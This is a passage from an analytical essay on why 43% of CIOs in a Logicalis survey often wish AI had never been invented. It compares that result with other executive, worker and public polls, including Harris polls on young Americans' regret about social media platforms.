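AI could also be good for a company and bad for its CIO. Suppose a forecasting tool brings the sales department a benefit of 10 but gives the IT department extra work and risk equivalent to a loss of 4. The company gains 6, so it buys the tool. If the board judges the CIO only on IT's costs and failures, the CIO sees only the loss. This could happen even if the company had no rivals, and the head of sales would have no reason to share the CIO's wish.

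This explanation holds only if other departments get most of the benefits, the CIO answers for most of the failures, and the CIO can't easily refuse. CIOs do seem to get blamed, since Hale (2026) reported in *The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business* that companies were holding them accountable when AI went wrong.

Whether CIOs can refuse AI is harder to judge. BCG found that 72% of chief executives considered themselves the main decision-maker on AI, twice the share a year earlier. In the Logicalis survey, 59% of respondents said they made the final decision on implementing AI. If the two samples came from similar companies, the chief executive and the CIO would both claim the decision in at least 31% of them. Both could be right, since a chief executive may decide that the company will use AI and leave the CIO to decide how. The CIO could then choose between suppliers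 but could not refuse AI altogether.

CIOs do have some power to stop AI projects, however. GFT (2026), a company that earns money from modernising older systems, surveyed 945 CIOs and chief technology officers at large companies and found that 84% had cancelled an AI project because such systems could not support it. Still, abandoning a project that won't work is easier than opposing AI in general.

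Chief executives share the risk with CIOs. Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey believed they could lose their jobs if AI did not pay off. A CIO whose project succeeds may also gain a larger budget and more influence, which can offset the risk.

### Mixed feelings

CIOs may simply value AI and still often resent the work it brings, without any strategic motive. This would require only that AI causes them recurring trouble and that they don't weigh its benefits every time they feel annoyed.

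In the student experiment, 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone at their university to leave the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it. The questions differed in scope, since the first covered four weeks at one university and the second covered the whole world. Even so, the share of people who wish a product away is a poor estimate of the share who would give something up to be rid of it.

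Mixed feelings are compatible with any pair of answers, so they don't explain why 43% of respondents had the wish rather than 10% or 80%. People also find plenty of tools annoying without wishing them away, as the 5% for navigation apps suggests. But those apps rarely create work for their users, whereas a CIO has to secure AI, train people to use it and explain its mistakes.

Wanting a slower pace is a milder kind of regret, and it may be very common. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. A CIO who thinks AI adoption is too fast could feel similarly about new AI models and still buy them.

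### How the reasons for adopting AI fit

In the 2026 report, 48% of respondents named demand for innovation as a driver of AI adoption, 38% named managing risk and compliance, and 37% said successful early trials had made them bolder. In its commentary, Logicalis adds that boards now ask how quickly they can introduce AI and what competitive advantage it will bring, but it gives no percentage for competition as a driver. Vanson Bourne may not have offered competition as an answer.

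"Demand for innovation" could include pressure from rivals, but it could equally mean a marketing department asking for a better tool or a chief executive wanting something they saw at a conference. The figure fits all three explanations.

Risk and compliance is a surprising reason to adopt a technology that many respondents considered risky. Part of the explanation may be that companies need AI to keep up with criminals who use it to find weaknesses faster. A CIO in that position could reasonably prefer that neither side had it. But risk and compliance also includes checking contracts against new regulations, which would be useful whether or not attackers used AI. Logicalis attributes the result to growing pressure from regulators. In Australia, 49% named risk and compliance as a reason, according to Lagonsin.

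Competition doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. More than a third of respondents said successful early trials had made their organisations bolder, which suggests that AI was useful to them regardless of what rivals were doing. A successful trial can still leave the CIO with the harder job of running the system for years, so this result fits well with the organisation getting the benefits while the CIO carries the burden, or with CIOs having mixed feelings about AI.

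In the survey, 56% of respondents named better forecasting as a benefit of AI, and 45% named customer experience. These would mostly help sales, finance and customer service, while IT would have to keep the systems running. Service delivery, also named by 45%, may include IT's own work, in which case the CIO benefits directly.

Competition could also erase some of these benefits. Better forecasts reduce waste whether or not a rival has them, but faster customer service may win fewer customers once every company offers it. The survey didn't separate gains in efficiency from gains at a competitor's expense. The published answers fit competition somewhat less well than the explanation that CIOs bear more of the burden of AI, mainly because respondents reported real benefits that other departments would share. The difference is modest, since nobody asked respondents about their rivals or about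 who got the blame.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

A better survey would ask CIOs to imagine their organisation giving up AI for a year, first alone and then along with every other organisation. For each case, it would ask whether the organisation would be better or worse off, and whether the CIO's own job would be better or worse. The answers should differ depending on why the CIO wishes AI had never been invented.

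| Reason for the wish | Only the CIO's organisation gives up AI | Every organisation gives up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Organisation worse off | Organisation better off |
| Divided costs | Organisation worse off, CIO's job better | Organisation worse off, CIO's job better |
| Mixed feelings | Organisation and CIO's job both worse off | Organisation and CIO's job both worse off |

The questions would have to state whether criminals also lose AI, because otherwise a CIO who bought it for defence would have to guess. Asking heads of sales and finance as well would test the idea of divided costs. If that idea is right, they should be less inclined than the CIO to wish AI away.

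Vanson Bourne could also borrow the method used with parents and ask how much a CIO would recommend spending on AI if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of competitors used it. If the amount rose steeply with the percentage, that would be evidence of competitive pressure, unless CIOs also took the higher percentages as a sign that AI works. The spending question should come before any mention of regret, so that CIOs who have just said they wish AI had never been invented don't feel obliged to name a smaller budget.

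## Do other surveys find the same wish?

No other published survey appears to have asked CIOs whether they wish AI had never been invented, so Logicalis's 43% has no direct comparison. In the closest result, 38% of office workers said they would remove generative AI from the world if they could. As a rough comparison with other technologies, 43% of young Americans wished Snapchat had never been invented, but only 21% wished the same of smartphones.

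Surveys about AI tend to conflate worry about what it may do, disappointment with what it has done, and the wish that it didn't exist. None of these implies the others. A parent may worry about cars and still want one, and a company disappointed with its chatbot may just want a better one. Sponsors have a commercial reason to ask executives about worry and disappointment, because suppliers can sell products that promise to address either. Sponsors don't have that reason to ask about the wish, since no product can undo AI's invention.

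### What technology leaders told other pollsters

Like the Logicalis survey, others have found that AI has spread faster than companies can control it. IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026) reports that 83% of senior technology executives agreed that AI adoption was already outpacing governance. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics interviewed 2,000 executives between January and April 2026, but IBM doesn't make clear whether the 83% covers all of them or only the 130 in Britain and Ireland.

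Either way, the 83% is well above the 62% of Logicalis respondents who had compromised on governance. Executives probably find it easier to agree that the rules are lagging than to admit they cut corners themselves.

The answers from IBM's 130 British and Irish respondents bear more directly on why a CIO might wish AI had never been invented. 62% said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control, and 73% said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track. This supports the idea that CIOs are blamed for AI that other departments chose, which Logicalis published almost nothing about. But with so few respondents, the margin of error on the 62% would be about eight percentage points even in a random sample.

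CIOs also fear for their jobs. Dataiku, which sells a platform for building AI systems, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 600 CIOs worldwide. According to ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks*, 74% thought their jobs would be at risk if their companies did not get measurable gains from AI. In GFT's survey of technology chiefs, which Wakefield Research conducted in August 2026, 89% worried that a wrong staffing decision while expanding AI could put their own jobs at risk. Both results fit Hale's report of CIOs taking the blame for AI failures.

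A CIO who fears losing their job over AI has good reason to resent it, but also a strong reason to make it succeed.

In Dataiku's survey, the result closest to the wish is that 74% of the CIOs regretted at least one major decision about AI in the previous eighteen months. That is much easier to agree with than the statement 43% accepted in Logicalis's survey, because a CIO could regret choosing the wrong supplier or waiting too long to buy anything. In an earlier survey by the software company Asana, reported by CIO Dive, one in four IT leaders regretted investing in AI so quickly, which is also a judgment about their own decisions rather than the technology.

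The surveys agree that returns from AI have been modest. Gibson (2026), in *'Volume is not value' when it comes to AI*, describes a Gartner survey of 2,002 CIOs and technology executives, conducted between May and July 2026. Only 13% reported that their enterprise had gained significant or transformational value from AI. While 58% were under increased pressure to cut costs with AI, 51% expected it to raise the total cost of their technology. Only 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI projects already in use.

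Gartner also reported a more favorable result, that 58% of executives had seen a positive return (Martins, 2026, *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*). The two results are compatible, since a return can be positive without being significant. They also fit the doubts about measurable value in the Logicalis survey. In GFT's survey, 89% were concerned that global investment in AI was growing faster than the value it could deliver, while 67% of Logicalis respondents worried about an AI bubble.

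| Sponsor | Respondents | Interviews | Subject of the question | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logicalis | 1,000 described as CIOs | End of 2025 | Wish that AI didn't exist | 43% often wish it had never been invented | Managed IT services |
| IBM | 2,000 technology executives | January to April 2026 | Worry about control | 83% say adoption outpaces governance | AI software and consulting |
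| Dataiku | 600 CIOs | Apparently before mid-2026 | Worry about their jobs | 74% at risk without measurable gains | An AI platform |
| GFT | 945 CIOs and chief technology officers | August 2026 | Failed projects | 84% had cancelled one because of old systems | Modernisation of old systems |
| Gartner | 2,002 CIOs and technology executives | May to July 2026 | Value gained | 13% report significant or transformational value | Research and advice |

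All five sponsors sell some kind of remedy, and their publicity tends to stress the problem it addresses. GFT emphasises outdated systems, IBM a lack of control and Logicalis a shortage of skills. Dataiku reported that 85% of respondents had seen projects delayed or stopped because they couldn't explain AI's results, and its chief executive advises CIOs to build systems they can explain. The respondents may well have all of these problems, but the surveys can't show which matters most because each sponsor chose what to ask about.

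Very high agreement is also normal in this kind of research. Six of the eight percentages in GFT's main findings lie between 84% and 99%. For example, 93% of respondents believed that running AI on old infrastructure without modernising it would eventually cause an enterprise-wide security crisis. By that standard, 43% is low. Many of Logicalis's respondents who agreed with other gloomy statements evidently did not wish that AI had never been invented.

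### Security chiefs with mixed feelings

Vanson Bourne, which did the interviews for Logicalis, had already found strong mixed feelings about AI in a 2024 survey for the security company Trellix. It surveyed 500 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for protecting an organisation's data and systems, in the United States and Canada. Trellix's *The Mind of the CISO* reports that 91% were excited about the opportunities AI would bring to their organisation, but 92% agreed that AI had made them contemplate their future as a CISO, and 68% said it had increased their daily stress.

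At least 83% of these CISOs must have been both excited about AI and prompted by it to think about their future, since 91% and 92% add up to 183%, which is 83 points over 100%. The Logicalis survey has no result this firm about mixed feelings, because its published percentages allow a wide range for most overlaps. But "contemplate" is vague enough to cover both a CISO who is about to resign and one who plans to learn new skills and stay.

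A survey by the IT services company NTT Data found more open dislike. Nearly half of the CISOs felt negative about introducing generative AI, according to IT Pro's *CEOs and CISOs at odds over the benefits of generative AI*, while 99% of senior executives expected their companies to invest more in it. The share is close to Logicalis's 43%, but these CISOs were judging generative AI projects inside their companies, and they could dislike those without wishing that nobody had the technology.

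### Office workers who would remove generative AI

Adaptavist, a consultancy that helps companies introduce new technology, sponsored the survey most like Logicalis's. It covered 2,500 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) in Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany and Spain. *Many workers would remove generative AI, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reported in July that 38% would remove generative AI tools altogether. Adaptavist's *Tackling the AI-driven 'white-collar exodus'* specifies that they would remove the tools "from the world altogether if given the choice".

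Adaptavist asked workers about making a choice, whereas Logicalis asked CIOs only whether they often had a wish. A choice is a stronger commitment, so fewer people should agree to it. Adaptavist's question also didn't open with a reminder of AI's challenges, as Logicalis's did, which should lower agreement further. But Adaptavist asked only about generative AI, so respondents could remove chatbots and keep their spam filters, which should raise agreement. Given these differences, Adaptavist's 38% of workers and Logicalis's 43% of CIOs are too close to show that CIOs dislike AI more than workers do.

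In the Adaptavist survey, four in ten Generation Z and millennial workers (roughly, those born since 1980) would remove generative AI, compared with 32% of Generation X and 29% of baby boomers. CIOs are mostly middle-aged or older. If Logicalis's respondents were too, the share who wished AI had never been invented was about ten percentage points higher than the share of workers their age who would remove generative AI.

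Seniority may explain some of that. In Adaptavist's sample, 46% of top executives were considering changing industry because of AI, compared with 33% of all respondents. Adaptavist's published findings don't include the share of top executives who would remove generative AI, which would be the closest comparison to the Logicalis result.

These workers were as inconsistent, or as ambivalent, as the CIOs. Two-thirds (67%) wanted their organisation to use more AI, and 73% said it made them more efficient. At least 5% wanted both more AI at work and none in the world, and the share would be about 25% if the two answers were unrelated. At least 11% wanted no AI in the world but said it made them more efficient.

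Salivio also published people's reasons for wanting AI gone, which Logicalis never did. Among those who would remove it, 31% mentioned reduced creativity, 29% misuse, and 28% surveillance and privacy. CIOs would surely give different answers, and might mention security far more often, but the lack of a dominant worry in Salivio's results is a reason to be wary of explaining the 43% by any one cause.

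Some of the objections seem to have little to do with the respondents' own jobs. Only 30% preferred work as it was before generative AI, while 26% had no preference. So at least 8% of the sample, or about a fifth of those who would remove the technology, did not prefer working without it. They may have been thinking about its effects on children, artists or politics. Some CIOs could have been too, in which case their wish would be weak evidence about the state of their IT departments.

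IT Brief UK says the online research company Attest carried out the Adaptavist survey, so the usual doubts about opt-in panels probably apply. Press coverage also distorted one of the results, much as it had with Logicalis. Adaptavist found that 65% regularly felt nostalgic for work before AI, but IT Pro's *Two-thirds of workers are so fed up with 'AI slop'* reported at one point that 65% "preferred the pre-AI era". The correct figure is 30%, which the article gives in its opening lines.

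Workers do share the CIOs' complaint that staff get too little AI training. Only 36% of American employees surveyed by the workforce organisation JFF said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI at work, according to CIO Dive.

### What the American public thinks

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, mostly about whether it worries them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52% of respondents in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from its own panel, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

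Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and more than a third did. Logicalis's respondents could presumably only agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned challenges and no benefits, so a CIO with evenly balanced feelings had no obvious answer to choose.

In 2026, nearly four in ten Americans surveyed by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, Semafor reported. Among those aged 18 to 29, nearly half believed this. Gallup noted that attitudes had been improving for two years before the increase.

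Gallup's question is the closest in meaning to the wish of those put to the general public. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good has a reason to prefer a world without it, unless they expect the balance to improve. The share who think so is also close to 43%. But Gallup's respondents were weighing good against harm, and the CIOs probably were not.

Americans have kept using AI even as they have soured on it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported in September 2026 that 68% used it for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in a year. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it. At least some of that use is not a free choice, just as it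 isn't for a CIO carrying out a board's plan.

The public is more critical of AI's pace than the CIOs are. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly. In the Logicalis survey, 51% of respondents thought adoption was too fast. The subjects differ slightly, since a CIO might be happy with the speed of research but unhappy with how fast colleagues adopt the results.

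Few Americans seem to want AI development halted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. A halt is a milder proposal than a world without AI, since it would leave today's AI in place. Many Americans could still wish AI had never been invented, because a person can regret an invention and also think it pointless, or dangerous, to stop work on it while other countries continue.

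### Wishing other technologies away

Pollsters have put almost the same words to young people about social media. In 2024 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic of social media, worked with the Harris Poll to survey 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27. The respondents went through a list of platforms and products and said of each whether they wished it "was never invented", according to an account by Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch that Willison (2025) quotes. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) and Fortune published these results:

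| Product | Wished it had never been invented |
|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 50% |
| TikTok | 47% |
| Snapchat | 43% |
| Facebook | 37% |
| Instagram | 34% |
| Smartphones | 21% |
| Messaging apps | 19% |
| Netflix | 17% |
| YouTube | 15% |

People don't automatically agree with such a statement. Young people use YouTube and smartphones constantly, yet most didn't wish they had never been invented. The 43% of CIOs who wished this about AI is similar to the share of young Americans who wished it about Snapchat, and about twice the share who wished it about smartphones, so CIOs seem to feel about AI roughly as young Americans feel about social media.

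The list also limits how many of the young adults could have been agreeing out of habit. Only 15% wished YouTube had never been invented, so at most 15% can have said yes to every item. If 15% of the respondents in each survey would have agreed with anything, then among the rest, about 33% would have wished AI had never been invented and about 7% would have wished the same of smartphones. Habitual agreement can't fully explain the gap between AI and smartphones unless it is much more common among executives than among young adults.

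Other differences between the surveys could have affected the answers. Haidt's respondents answered for themselves about products they could delete, while the CIOs answered about a technology they have to manage for others. People who run company email systems may have wished email had never been invented, too. Harris also asked whether respondents had the wish without using the word "often" and apparently without an introduction about challenges. The Logicalis question included both, which probably pushed the CIOs' answers in opposite directions.

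These figures also vary a lot with the sample and the question. Harris found more regret about TikTok than about Instagram, but in the experiment on leaving social media, more users preferred a world without Instagram than one without TikTok. That experiment covered students who used the platforms, whereas Harris's respondents included people who might never have opened TikTok. According to a personal blog post, muratesmer's *Gen Z Wants Out*, a later Harris poll in March 2026 found that only 25% of Generation Z wished TikTok had never been invented. The drop from 47% may come from a change in who answered.

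So 43% is not unusual for a technology that many people use and distrust. It falls within the 34% to 50% range for the five social media platforms, and it is close to the share of workers who would remove generative AI. It would be unusual for an ordinary working tool, if smartphones and messaging apps are a fair guide. It is unclear whether it is unusual for CIOs. Logicalis could find out by asking its next thousand respondents the same question about AI, email, cloud computing and smartphones. If 40% of them often wished email had never been invented, the AI result would seem to reflect frustration with the job rather than with AI in particular.
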